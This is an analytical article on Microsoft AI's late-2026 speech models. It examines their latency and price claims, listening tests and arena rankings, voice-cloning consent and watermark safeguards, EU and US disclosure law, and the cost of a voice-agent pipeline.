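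Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026) gives a third figure, reporting that Flash generates 45 seconds of audio with an end-to-end latency of 150 ms. The 150 ms is more plausibly the delay before playback starts, with the model accounting for 45 ms and the network and other software for the rest. Generating the whole clip in 150 ms would be 300 times faster than playback, five times the rate claimed for MAI-Voice-1. The evidence is weak in any case, because AI agents write the site's articles, no person reads them before publication, and "45 seconds" may be a mistake for 45 milliseconds.

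Measurements of the previous generation suggest that inference latency leaves out much of the wait before playback. The OpenRouter listing for MAI-Voice-2-Flash, Microsoft's first Flash model, gives a median of 0.88 seconds before playback can start, compared with 1.06 seconds for MAI-Voice-2. Flash therefore started only 17% sooner, although Microsoft AI called it twice as fast.

A large fixed delay outside the models would explain the discrepancy. If that delay was the same for both models and Flash halved the remaining time, the fixed part was 0.70 seconds, and the models themselves took 0.36 and 0.18 seconds. With the same fixed delay, the October models would start after about 1.25 and 0.75 seconds, assuming Microsoft's figures measure the time to the first sound. Flash would still save half a second, but it would be 1.7 times as fast rather than 12 times as fast. The estimate is rough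 because OpenRouter's customers may have sent different kinds of text to each model.

### The claims of 55% faster and 60% cheaper

According to 李, Microsoft also says that Flash has 55% faster inference and costs about 60% less than comparable models. Microsoft AI's product page doesn't repeat either claim. 李 doesn't name the comparable models or give a baseline for the speed, though arithmetic can rule out some baselines.

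"55% faster" could mean that the time falls by 55%, or that the speed rises by 55%, which would cut the time by only 35%. Neither reading fits a comparison with MAI-Voice-2.1, because going from 550 ms to 45 ms cuts the time by 92%. A time of 45 ms implies a baseline of 100 ms under the first reading and about 70 ms under the second.

The most likely baseline is MAI-Voice-2-Flash, the model that the new Flash replaces. A latency of 100 ms for that model would be lower than the 180 ms estimated from OpenRouter's figures, but the estimate is too rough to rule out 100 ms. Microsoft called the first Flash twice as fast as MAI-Voice-2, so MAI-Voice-2 would have a latency of about 200 ms. MAI-Voice-2.1, at 550 ms, would then take almost three times as long as its predecessor. Microsoft may have accepted a slower model for better quality, or the published ratios and latencies may measure different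 things.

The price claim is easier to test. Flash costs $15 per million characters, 32% less than MAI-Voice-2.1 at $22. A 60% saving would require a price of $8.80. The first Flash also cost $15, so its users save nothing on the list price by switching. For $15 to be 60% cheaper, the comparable models would have to cost about $37.50. Microsoft may have meant other companies' models, but customers can't check the claim without knowing which ones. Microsoft may also have meant the cost of running the model, which can differ from the price.

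### Ways to make a speech model faster

Microsoft has not published how it made Flash faster. Neither its October product page nor its catalogue entry for the first Flash mentions a method. Research on speech generation describes several, each of which reduces quality in its own way.

One is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. At each step, a model that predicts speech codes gives every possible next code a probability. A recording shows the smaller model only the code that occurred, while the larger model's probabilities also show which other codes would have sounded almost as good. The smaller model is faster because a GPU serving a single caller spends much of each step reading the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory. A model with a quarter of the weights can take roughly a quarter of the time per step.

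A smaller model has less capacity to learn what was rare in its training data, such as unusual names, less common languages and extreme emotions. It can also inherit the larger model's mistakes. A small network doesn't guarantee a very quick start either. The smallest model in the *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* takes 97 ms to produce its first sound, about twice Microsoft's figure for Flash.

Developers can also reduce the number of generation steps. Qwen3-TTS takes 12.5 steps per second of speech, so a four-second sentence needs 50. At a hypothetical 10 ms per step, the sentence would take 500 ms. A model that predicted two steps at once would need only 250 ms if predicting both took no longer than predicting one. However, it would choose the second set of codes without access to the first, which can produce slurred or skipped sounds. Other models start from random noise and refine the whole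 utterance over several passes. Using fewer passes saves time but can make the sound less detailed.

The benefit depends on which stage becomes faster. Based on Du and colleagues' timings, halving the time spent on one-by-one prediction in the original IndexTTS-2 would cut the total time by at least 40%, while halving the time spent on all the other stages would cut it by less than 10%.

Streaming shortens the wait for the first sound but doesn't reduce the total computation, and it made speech slightly less natural in tests by Du and colleagues. The loss can be greater if the model starts before it has the whole text, as *FlashTTS* and similar models can. If a language model has written only "You're flying to Oslo", the sentence could continue with "on Monday" or "aren't you?", and the speech model must choose the pitch of the opening words without knowing which. Microsoft says in documentation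 written before the October release that MAI-Voice models use the whole text to adapt their tone. A model that works this way would lose some of that advantage if it had to start with half a sentence.

Flash's lower price is weak evidence that Microsoft reduced the delay by using a smaller network or fewer steps, since either would also reduce the cost of generating speech. Streaming alone would not reduce that cost, and giving each request more hardware would increase it. The evidence is weak because companies don't set prices by computing cost alone.

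### What Flash gives up in quality

Microsoft AI has not published a listening test between Flash and MAI-Voice-2.1. It compared only MAI-Voice-2.1 with MAI-Voice-2, and it combined both October models' results against human recordings into one score of 50.3%. If each model accounted for half of the judgements, that score could come from two equal results, or from 45% for Flash and almost 56% for MAI-Voice-2.1. Microsoft's advice to use MAI-Voice-2.1 where fidelity matters implies that Flash is worse in some respect, but doesn't show by how much.

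OpenRouter's ranking of speech models gives some outside evidence about the previous generation. The table shows where each model placed among 35 or 36 models on the same prompts:

| Prompt | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | MAI-Voice-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain English sentence | Tied 1st | Tied 1st |
| Written cues such as "[whispering]" | Tied 18th | Tied 1st |
| Sentence moving from English to Spanish | Tied 23rd | Tied 1st |
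| Sentence entirely in Spanish | 24th | 15th |
| Sigh and laugh | Tied 20th | Tied 20th |

The first Flash kept up on plain English and tied for first on a paragraph of about 150 words, so length alone did not expose a weakness. It fell behind when the prompt called for a whisper or a change of language, abilities that a smaller model might well lose first.

However, a small change of prompt can greatly change a model's rank. The first Flash came 35th of 36 on "Route 6 Espresso is open till nine." but tied for first on a longer sentence that begins with the same words. Developers choosing between the October models would learn more from a blind comparison in the languages and styles their product will use. With 400 independent judgements, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

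### A phone agent, an audiobook and a game character

For a phone agent, Flash is the better choice. If 550 ms is the time to the first sound, MAI-Voice-2.1 would use almost all of the 600 ms after which listeners start to suspect an unwelcome answer, leaving little time for transcription, the language model and the network. The delay recurs with every reply, so over a call with 20 replies, the 505 ms difference between the models adds about ten seconds of silence. Callers on a traditional phone line also wouldn't hear the full fidelity of MAI-Voice-2.1.

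The company should test how Flash reads names, amounts and codes, since a wrong digit does more harm than a flat tone. The first Flash tied for first on a set of driving directions with abbreviations and units, but it tied for only 14th on a line with an invoice total, a date and a reference code. The company can still use MAI-Voice-2.1 for greetings and other fixed messages.

MAI-Voice-2.1 is the better choice for an audiobook, because nobody is waiting while the software generates it. If a publisher split a novel into 500 passages and each took an extra half-second to start, the whole job would take about four minutes longer. Flash would save about $3 on a 450,000-character novel ($6.75 instead of $9.90), which is trivial compared with the cost of having someone check eight hours of audio.

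Microsoft AI had already listed audiobooks as a use of MAI-Voice-2. Microsoft's sample notebook for that model's preview describes splitting long texts into chunks and carrying context from one chunk to the next, which should help keep the tone steady between chunks. The October product page doesn't mention this technique, so a publisher may want to listen to a full chapter before committing to a book.

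The choice of model for a game character depends on when the lines are written. If the lines are already in the script, the studio can generate several versions with MAI-Voice-2.1, pick the best and include the recordings in the game. Generating three versions of each of 10,000 lines, at 60 characters a line, would cost about $40.

Flash is more suitable if a language model writes the character's answers during play. In a game running at 60 frames per second, a 550 ms delay leaves the character silent for 33 frames, compared with about three for a 45 ms delay. The studio has reason to check whispers and shouts with particular care, because the first Flash ranked lower on written cues.

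Many characters would need both scripted and live lines. Microsoft doesn't state whether a voice sounds the same in the two models, and a player might notice if a character's voice changed slightly between scripted and live lines. A studio that hears a difference could use Flash for all of that character's lines and keep MAI-Voice-2.1 for characters with only scripted lines.

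## How human the voices sound: Microsoft's listening tests

Microsoft AI published two listening tests with the October models, both labelled "Internal". In the first, listeners compared MAI-Voice-2.1 with MAI-Voice-2 and chose the newer model 58.9% of the time, which is good evidence of an improvement. In the second, which the company calls a Turing test, 50.3% rated its voices as at least as human-like as recordings of people. This figure is easy to misread because it counts ties in the model's favour.

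### MAI-Voice-2.1 against MAI-Voice-2

The preference test used 5,032 judgements. If they were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 58.9% share is 1.96 × √(0.589 × 0.411 ÷ 5,032), or about 1.4 percentage points, which puts the true share between roughly 57.5% and 60.3%.

The judgements may well not have been independent. Researchers often play many pairs of clips to each listener, and someone who likes brisk voices will tend to favour the brisker model. Fifty judgements from that person carry less information than one judgement each from fifty people. If 100 listeners each judged about 50 pairs, with a correlation of 0.1 between any two judgements by the same listener, the margin of error would be about 3.3 points. The whole range would still lie above 50%, so chance is a poor explanation for the result.

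A preference of 59 to 41 means that listeners chose the new model in about six comparisons in ten, but it doesn't measure how much better the model sounds. If listeners heard no difference in 82% of the pairs and guessed, but always preferred the new model in the other 18%, the result would be 59%. A slight improvement in every sentence that listeners only sometimes noticed could produce the same number. The difference matters to developers because, in the first case, MAI-Voice-2.1 would fix particular faults and otherwise sound the same.

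In the June comparison, which Microsoft described as blind, 72% of listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2 to MAI-Voice-1. Microsoft said listeners cited clearer articulation, more natural pacing and higher audio fidelity. Microsoft AI gives no such details for the October comparison. Its chart is labelled only "Preferred (%)", so listeners may have been choosing the clearer, more pleasant or more human voice. The two shares add up to 100%, so either listeners could not declare a tie or the company left ties out.

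### The Turing test and its ties

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to spoken interaction with speech-to-speech systems. In Microsoft's narrower test, listeners rated how human-like the voices sounded, so a model can do well without understanding what it says.

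Microsoft AI defines the 50.3% as the share of listeners who rated its voice "equally or more human-like" than human recordings. The other 49.7% rated the human recording more human-like. Because the 50.3% includes ties and the company doesn't say how many there were, we can't tell how often listeners rated the AI voice more human-like. The figure is therefore different from the roughly even split expected if listeners had to pick the human from two clips they couldn't tell apart.

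| Share of ties | Machine more human-like | Human more human-like | Machine's share when ties are left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.3% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| 10.5% | 39.8% | 49.7% | 44.5% |
| 20% | 30.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| 39.8% | 10.5% | 49.7% | 17.4% |

Two of these tie rates come from real tests. The 10.5% is from Microsoft AI's June comparison of MAI-Voice-2 with human recordings. The 39.8% is from Voice Arena's *TTS Benchmark · June 2026* (2026), which collected 44,387 votes on nine speech models in six languages. Voters in that benchmark answered a different question about different models, so its tie rate illustrates how large the share can be but is not an estimate for Microsoft's test.

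If each of the 4,000 listeners made one judgement, a tie rate above about 4% would mean that they preferred the human recordings by more than chance could easily explain. The tie rate was probably higher than that if listeners were allowed to call two good voices equal. Listeners who heard a difference therefore probably found the human recording more human more often than the model's, which is a strong result for a speech model but falls short of parity.

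If the June ties are also counted in the machine's favour, MAI-Voice-2 scores 56%, which is higher than the October score. This doesn't establish that the October models are worse, because the June question was about preference, the languages may have changed, and the October score combines MAI-Voice-2.1 with Flash, which may have lowered it.

Microsoft AI also invites visitors to its product page to pick the real voice, and tells them that two in three listeners picked a synthetic one. Random guessing would produce that figure if listeners chose from one real clip and two synthetic ones. If they chose between one of each, it would mean that the synthetic voice sounded more real than the human one. Microsoft AI doesn't give the number of listeners for this claim either.

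### What Microsoft left out

The company doesn't name the languages in either test. If it spread 4,000 judgements evenly over 23 languages and two models, each combination had about 87, so the average could hide a weak language even more easily than in June. If it tested only English, the result doesn't measure the other 22.

Clip length matters because listeners need time to recognize a synthetic voice. A lifeless rhythm that goes unnoticed in a three-second clip may be obvious in a thirty-second one. For this reason, Design Arena's *Audio Realism Benchmark*, an outside test of how human synthetic voices sound, drops very short turns from its phone-agent prompts. Most of the benchmark's prompts are no longer than about 40 words, or 15 seconds.

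The choice of test sentences matters at least as much. On OpenRouter's shared prompts, the first Flash model tied for first of 36 on the single word "No." and tied for 31st on "No, no, no, no, no. Not tonight." A person would normally vary the five repetitions. Design Arena takes its prompts from transcripts of real speech and leaves in the hesitations and false starts, which are harder to voice than a polished script. It also keeps the 500 scored prompts private so developers can't tune a model to them. Microsoft AI hasn't published its test sentences or explained how it chose them.

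The human recordings set the standard for the synthetic voices, and a bored volunteer reading from a sheet is easier to match than an actor. The human and synthetic clips also need the same processing, since background hiss or a difference in volume could reveal which is human. According to its *human baseline*, Vapi normalises the loudness of its human recordings and converts them to MP3, as it does with the synthetic clips. Microsoft AI doesn't describe its speakers or how it processed the recordings.

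Neither test includes a model from another company, so a customer choosing between Microsoft and ElevenLabs, for example, learns only that Microsoft's new voice beats its old one and comes fairly close to a person. Other companies' voices also come close. In July 2026 Vapi, which sells software for voice agents, reported that the top models in its own blind test were within a few points of a real person. Microsoft was not among the nine other providers Vapi listed.

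### How an arena turns votes into ranks

In the best-known outside comparisons, called arenas, listeners vote on pairs of clips from many companies' models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs one of these arenas. According to its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, a listener hears two clips of the same text in random order, without the models' names, and must choose one. Most votes come from a paid panel, which for English consists of native speakers living in the US or UK.

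A simple count of wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Artificial Analysis therefore fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every speech model a rating R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) ÷ 400))

A computer then searches for the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so Artificial Analysis fixes one model at 1,000 and rates the others relative to it. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, A is rated about 70 points above B, and B about 70 above C. The formula then predicts that A would beat C in 69% of votes, even if nobody has compared the two.

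That prediction assumes that all listeners judge quality on a single scale. The assumption fails if A sounds better when whispering and C sounds better in Spanish, because the winner then depends on the prompt.

### Where Microsoft's models stand

In early August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked MAI-Voice-1 63rd of 92 models, each speaking with its maker's own voices. The last column is calculated from the published scores using the formula above.

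| Model | Rank | Score (95% interval) | Predicted share of votes against MAI-Voice-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 | 1 | 1,229 (±16) | 76% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus | 2 | 1,227 (±16) | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 3 | 1,212 (±13) | 74% |
| Azure HD 2.5 | 22 | 1,122 (±13) | 63% |
| MAI-Voice-1 | 63 | 1,028 (±13) | – |
| Azure Neural | 64 | 1,026 (±19) | 50% |

MAI-Voice-1 ranked poorly for a model that Microsoft had opened to developers only four months earlier. Given the intervals, its true rank could have been anywhere from 56th to 68th. Azure HD 2.5, from Microsoft's older line of speech products, scored 94 points higher at the same price of $22 per million characters. MAI-Voice-1 was level with Azure Neural, which dates from 2018.

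The August list predates the October models and did not include MAI-Voice-2, then two months old. MAI-Voice-1's score can't be used for the later models, because Artificial Analysis starts each materially updated model with no votes from earlier versions. Competitors had also advanced by mid-November, when Artificial Analysis' *Best Provider Voice Text to Speech (TTS) Models* ranked ElevenLabs' Eleven v4 first, with a score of 1,341.

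Microsoft's own tests allow a rough guess at MAI-Voice-2.1's score on the arena's scale, where a 72.1% preference is worth about 165 points and a 58.9% preference about 62. Adding both to MAI-Voice-1's score gives about 1,255, which would have led the August list but, if the scale has stayed the same, would be well short of Eleven v4. The guess deserves little weight because it combines one outside test with two company tests whose voices and sentences are unknown. Artificial Analysis can chain results because it puts every model through the same voting procedure. If Microsoft's listeners heard mostly the kinds of speech it had worked to improve, the estimate is too high.

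### Problems with listening tests in general

Older research mostly used the mean opinion score, in which listeners rate a clip from 1 to 5. Listeners use the scale differently, and even one person's ratings can drift with their headphones or mood. According to Design Arena, modern models also score so near the top that the ratings no longer distinguish them. Researchers have therefore moved to asking listeners directly how human a voice sounds. *Audio Turing Test* (2025) had 857 native Chinese speakers judge clips made from deliberately difficult text. It also trained a model to predict the listeners' verdicts, so that developers can check a new version of a speech model without recruiting a panel each time.

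Paired votes can be skewed because a listener may simply like one speaker's voice more. Artificial Analysis addresses this with a second arena in which all models imitate the same recorded speakers. Vapi's test also gives the competing models a shared voice, and its results differ from those of the Artificial Analysis arena where companies use their own voices. Cartesia's Sonic 3.5 ranked fifth of 92 in Artificial Analysis' August list and 14th in Vapi's. The two tests also use different listeners and texts, so the voice may not fully explain the difference, but a model's rank clearly depends on the test. Some of the preference for MAI-Voice-2.1 in Microsoft's comparison of its own two models could likewise have come from more attractive voices.

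A single percentage also doesn't show why listeners preferred a voice. Askable Labs' *voice preference eval* makes this criticism of aggregate scores and introduces a test that records the reasons for each choice. The test uses 100 quotations from interviews with real people, with the original recordings as the baseline. *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes a much larger effort, with 785,000 human ratings of TTS models. It reports that naturalness, expressiveness, reliability and a stable vocal identity are largely independent of one another, so a model can lead on naturalness and still fail to keep the same voice throughout a long passage.

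The clearest omission from Microsoft's listening tests is whether the voice reads the text correctly. A listener asked which voice sounds more human may choose one that misreads an email address, particularly if the correct text isn't on the screen. Artificial Analysis tests pronunciation separately, by having reviewers listen to sentences containing items such as "6'2"", "Chapter XVII" or the file name ".env.local" and judge whether the model read each one correctly. That score may matter more to a bank or an airline than a few points of human-likeness, but Microsoft AI published no comparable figure for either October model.

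## Copying a voice from a short recording, and the consent rules

Both of Microsoft AI's October models support voice prompting, which much of the industry calls voice cloning. An airline can use it to give its phone agent the voice of the actor in its advertisements, and someone who is losing their speech can use it to keep speaking in their own voice. A fraudster could also use it to phone a customer in their bank manager's voice, so Microsoft restricts access and requires the speaker's recorded consent.

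### How a model copies an unfamiliar voice

The older way to copy a voice is fine-tuning, which means continuing a model's training on recordings of one person. This changes the model's weights, so a developer with ten voices must store and run ten versions of the model. Voice prompting keeps the weights the same and supplies a recording of the voice as an input with the text. It works because the model has trained on many speakers and learned to predict how a voice will sound from the speech that came before, which it can also do for a speaker who was not in the training data.

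The recording can enter the model in two ways. In the first, which VALL-E pioneered, the recording acts as an example. A codec converts it into codes, and the model generates new speech as if it were continuing the same recording. If r stands for the codes of the recording and c₁ to cₙ for the codes of the new speech, the model computes

P(c₁, …, cₙ | text, r) = ∏ P(cₜ | c₁, …, cₜ₋₁, text, r)

Every new code depends on r, which keeps the voice consistent throughout. Qwen3-TTS uses 200 codes per second, so a five-second clip becomes 1,000 codes and a one-minute clip becomes 12,000. The longer clip contains more information about the speaker but takes more computation.

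In the second method, a separate network condenses the recording into a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes the voice. The list is the same length whether the clip lasts five seconds or sixty, and a service can store it and reuse it for every request. Because the embedding is a short summary, it may keep a speaker's pitch and timbre but lose details such as their habit of pausing before a name.

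Microsoft's publications don't make clear which method its models use. The model card for MAI-Voice-2 lists the speaker's audio among the inputs, which suggests the first method. Microsoft's sample code for MAI-Voice-1 refers to a stored speaker profile inside a "ttsembedding" tag, which suggests the second. The tag is weak evidence because Microsoft also uses it for Dragon V2.1, a separate voice model, and because a profile could contain the recording itself.

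The copying method could affect Flash's speed. If the service has to process the recording again for each reply, a copied voice will start later than a prebuilt one. Microsoft AI doesn't say which kind of voice it used to measure the 45 ms latency.

### How long the recording must be

Microsoft AI advertises that MAI-Voice-2.1 can copy a voice from 5 seconds of recorded speech, but doesn't say whether that is a minimum or a recommendation. The recording lengths it gives for earlier models vary, even for a single model. *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* (Bohan_Li1, 2025) gives another range for Dragon V2.1.

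| Model | Length of recording | Where Microsoft gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Dragon V2.1 | 5–90 seconds | Announcement, July 2025 |
| MAI-Voice-1 | Up to 120 seconds | Model card, April 2026 |
| MAI-Voice-2 | 5–60 seconds | Model card, June 2026 |
| MAI-Voice-2 | 10–120 seconds | Developer documentation |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | 5–60 seconds | Foundry catalogue, July 2026 |
| MAI-Voice-2.1 | 5 seconds | Product page, October 2026 |

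A recording of 10 to 60 seconds satisfies all the earlier ranges, and a developer has little reason to supply less. Five seconds of speech at an ordinary pace holds about 12 words, which is enough to convey pitch and timbre but not every sound of English, or how the person apologises or laughs. The model has to fill those gaps from other speakers in its training data, so the copy may be convincing in a neutral sentence but generic in an emotional one.

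The quality of the clip matters as well as its length. Microsoft says in the catalogue entry for the first Flash model that the recording strongly affects the output, and recommends natural, conversational delivery at moderate energy.

### Microsoft's four steps

Microsoft AI described the access procedure in the model cards for MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Voice-2. It runs through Personal Voice, Microsoft's existing service for copying voices. Microsoft also promises on the October product page that voices can be used only with authorisation and consent, and 李 reports consent safeguards for both new models.

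A company first applies for Limited Access. Microsoft checks whether the applicant is eligible, and it reserves some restricted features for "managed customers", who work with a Microsoft account team. In mid-2025 it was not accepting requests to become a managed customer. Requiring approval keeps out anonymous users and gives Microsoft an identifiable company to hold responsible, but it can't guarantee how that company or its employees will behave afterward. It may also exclude small developers with good uses for the feature.

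The company then uploads a recorded statement from the speaker. In the English version, speakers state their name and say they know that a named company will use recordings of their voice "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". The statement takes about ten seconds to read, twice the length of the clip that Microsoft AI advertises. It must be in the same language as the voice sample. The company also types in the speaker's name and its own, and both must match the names in the recording. Microsoft uses the statement to verify that the person consenting is the person in the sample.

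Matching the consent statement to the voice sample is the most important step, because it means a company can't simply upload a podcast clip of a stranger. But a match shows only that the same person made both recordings. Microsoft's instructions don't mention an identity document, so the check doesn't establish that the speaker gave their real name. The statement also doesn't cover what the voice will say, in which languages or for how long. An actor who reads it acknowledges a synthetic voice in general, and would need a contract to limit its use to flight information for two years, for example.

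In the third step, the Personal Voice software creates a voice profile from the statement and the sample. In Microsoft's sample code, later requests contain the profile's identifier instead of a new recording, so each use of the voice is tied to a profile that required consent. The customer can't later change the speaker's name, the company's name or the locale on the consent record, so a company that changes its name would presumably need a new statement. The profile doesn't protect the speaker from someone who gains access to the company's account, so the company also needs ordinary security measures, such as strong passwords and restricted permissions.

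In the last step, synthesis, the company sends text with the profile's identifier and receives speech. None of the four steps requires the speaker to approve the text, so a person who consented to having their voice copied has no technical control over what the company makes it say.

When it launched MAI-Voice-2, Microsoft AI claimed that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible". The documented procedure supports only a narrower claim, that Microsoft's service will not create a profile unless someone with the same voice has recorded a statement. Customers who use Personal Voice within Microsoft's video translation service, which dubs a film or clip into another language, don't have to submit a separate consent recording for each speaker. Bohan_Li1 says the translation service uses Dragon V2.1, so this exception doesn't contradict the claim about MAI-Voice-2, but it does show that Microsoft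 requires the consent recording for particular products rather than for all voice copying.

### What an approved company may do with the voice

Contract terms prohibit much of the misuse that the technical steps don't prevent. The April 2024 version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* requires customers to disclose that a voice is synthetic. It forbids unsolicited phone calls, impersonating anyone without explicit permission, and simulating politicians or government officials, even if they agree. A customer who breaks the law with the service loses access to it. These terms deter companies that have something to lose, but Microsoft can act only after it learns of a breach, and it relies partly on a public portal for reporting abuse.

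Stricter terms apply when a company lets its users copy voices, for example in an app that reads messages aloud. Users may copy only their own voice. They must record it inside the app, reading a script that changes each time, and the app must block pre-recorded audio. The app must also let users withdraw their voice at any time.

In mid-2025, Microsoft's list of approved uses allowed a personal voice in an application only if the customer constrained the output and the voice did not read "user-generated or open-ended content". Its examples of permitted applications included voice assistants in smart devices. It is hard to tell whether this rule allows a voice agent to speak a language model's replies to a caller. The customer constrains the replies through its instructions to the model, but nobody writes or approves the sentences in advance.

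Microsoft now promotes agents of roughly this kind. *Turn enterprise knowledge into a personalized voice and avatar agent in minutes*, from 30 October 2026, suggests a shop assistant with the voice of the brand's spokesperson and "office hours" with a copy of an expert. It still requires a voice sample and the speaker's recorded consent, and tells customers to adapt the ideas to their approved use. Its demonstration answers questions about Theodore Roosevelt in a stock voice rather than an imitation of his. An airline would be wise to get approval for its specific agent before it pays an actor.

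### Recognising a copied voice

Microsoft AI's evidence suggests that listeners can't reliably notice a good copy. With MAI-Voice-2, it published clips in five languages that switch between a human recording and the model partway through, and invited visitors to find the switch. It claimed the copies were indistinguishable from the real speaker but gave no number of listeners or error rate. The October listening tests measured how human a voice sounded, not whether it passed for a particular person.

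Those tests also differ from a real fraudulent call. The victim hears the voice over a phone line, has no genuine recording for comparison and may be frightened, all of which probably makes a copy harder to detect. But a victim who knows the real person well may notice an odd choice of words that a stranger in a listening test would miss.

A watermark is a pattern in the audio that listeners don't notice but software can detect. According to Bohan_Li1, Microsoft automatically adds one to speech from personal voices, and its detector was more than 99.7% accurate on average across "various audio editing scenarios". Microsoft says the watermark identifies both its service and the specific voice. That could help an investigator trace a recording to a customer.

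The accuracy figure comes from Microsoft's own test, and the announcement doesn't give separate rates for missed watermarks and false alarms. When watermarked speech is rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a bank screens 100,000 calls, 100 of which contain watermarked speech, with a detector that misses 0.3% of watermarks and wrongly flags 0.3% of other calls. It would find nearly all of the 100 but also flag about 300 calls without a watermark, so about three in four alarms would be false.

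The October models may produce this watermark, because the MAI models use the Personal Voice software for copied voices. However, Microsoft described the watermark before any MAI voice model was available to developers, and the October product page and the model cards for MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-Voice-2 don't mention one. Microsoft described it only for personal voices, so speech from a prebuilt voice such as Harper may have no watermark.

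Detection was also limited to eligible customers, who had to request it from Microsoft, so a person with a suspicious voicemail could not simply check the file. Even with a detector, a missing Microsoft mark would not show that a voice was real, because the speech could come from another company's model.

### How Speechify checks consent

Speechify, which sells speech software to developers, also checks that the consenting speaker's voice matches the voice being copied. Speechify's *Voice cloning consent* describes a move away from a weaker system in which the developer only supplied the speaker's name and email address. Under the new system, Speechify issues a phrase, the speaker reads it aloud, and the software compares the recording with both the phrase and the voice sample. Speechify refuses the request if the speaker misreads the phrase, the voices don't match or the recording is unusable.

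The main difference is in what the speaker says. Speechify's phrase is specific to one request, which ties the speaker's participation to the creation of that voice. Microsoft's statement has standard wording but names the company, so it is a better record of whom the speaker was dealing with. Microsoft requires a changing script only in apps that let the public copy voices, where it applies to the voice sample. Microsoft also reviews the company and its intended use beforehand, a step that doesn't appear in Speechify's description of its consent check.

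Speechify's change doesn't affect the identifiers of existing voices, so voices that developers created with only a name and an email address seem to remain usable. A stricter check on new voices wouldn't protect a person whose voice somebody had already copied. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves. A fair comparison would need an outside test of how often each system accepts the wrong speaker. Microsoft's documentation doesn't give that figure.

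### Disclosure law in the EU and the United States

Even if the speaker has consented, a company may still have duties to the people who hear the voice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that talk to people to design those systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate audio must also mark the output in a machine-readable way. This marking duty applies to prebuilt voices as well as copied ones, and it makes the uncertainty about Microsoft's watermark a legal matter as well as a technical one.

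The EU AI Act requires a company that uses AI to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. Its definition of a deepfake includes audio that resembles a real person and would falsely appear authentic, which fits a good copy of an actor's voice. The disclosure can be lighter for evidently artistic or fictional works, such as a dramatised audiobook. Under the Act's original timetable, these duties began on 2 August 2026, two months before Microsoft released the October models.

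The main US rule on such calls is the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. It restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice", and in February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that this includes AI-generated voices. A company generally needs the recipient's consent before its agent phones them, with exceptions such as emergencies. The rule applies to Harper as well as to copied voices, and the actor's consent doesn't replace the recipient's. It doesn't restrict agents that only answer incoming calls.

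The Supreme Court ruled in 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the Commission's reading of the Act, so a court could in principle disagree about AI voices. But the Act uses the words "artificial voice", so it would be risky for a company to rely on that. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was wilful, so 10,000 reminder calls without consent could cost a company $5 million or more.

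## The three October models as a voice-agent pipeline: delay and cost

In a voice agent that uses the October models, MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming transcribes the caller, a language model chosen by the developer writes the reply, and either Flash or MAI-Voice-2.1 speaks it. Based on the published figures, if the language model takes 400 ms, then with Flash the reply would start 575 ms after the caller stops speaking, compared with 1,080 ms for MAI-Voice-2.1. These delays exclude network time and end-of-turn detection. A ten-minute call costs about 16 cents with Flash and 19 cents with MAI-Voice-2.1, excluding the language model.

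### MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming

At its release, MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming was the most accurate of 38 live transcription models in Artificial Analysis' ranking. 李 reports that its word error rate was 2.5% and that it returned the final text about 0.13 seconds after speech ended. The previous leader, xAI's Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0, had a word error rate of 2.7% and took 0.49 seconds.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced this test in June. It streams about eight hours of recordings to each model, uses separate software to detect the end of speech, and times how long the model then takes to return a transcript marked as final. According to Le Fil IA, half of the test is AA-AgentTalk, a private set of recordings. The other half comes from European Parliament speeches and company earnings calls. Because AA-AgentTalk is private, developers can't easily tune a model to it.

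Microsoft's lead in accuracy is small. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is about 140 of the 72,000 words in eight hours of speech at 150 words a minute. The lead in speed is more useful to a voice agent, since 360 ms is a noticeable part of any pause. Some models are faster but make more mistakes. Cartesia's Ink-2, for example, returns its final text in 70 ms with a WER of 4.0%. The ranking also changes quickly. In June the best score was 3.59%, and Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 was less than two weeks old when Microsoft overtook it.

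A WER of 2.5% means one error in every 40 words. If errors were random, about a quarter of 12-word questions would contain at least one. But errors cluster in noisy or heavily accented speech, so most callers would have fewer errors and a few would have many more. WER also gives every error equal weight, although mistaking "fifty" for "fifteen" does more harm than dropping "the".

Microsoft AI says the model handles 60 languages and continuously detects which one the caller is using, but there is little evidence of its accuracy across them. For MAI-Transcribe-2, its batch model for finished recordings, the company reports an average WER of 3.4% in 25 languages on FLEURS, a multilingual benchmark. It gives no FLEURS score for the streaming model.

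The streaming model also lacks the batch model's speaker labels, word timestamps and keyword biasing, which lets a developer supply a list of unusual terms for the model to recognise. Speaker labels matter little on an ordinary call, because the phone system can keep the caller's audio separate from the agent's, but they would help if two callers were sharing a speakerphone.

The lack of keyword biasing is more serious. A pharmacy's agent needs to recognise drug names, and an airline's needs to recognise airports and fare types. A developer can list these terms in the language model's instructions, so that it can infer that "met forming" is probably metformin. This works less well for booking codes, where one wrong letter can produce another valid code, so the agent should read them back to the caller.

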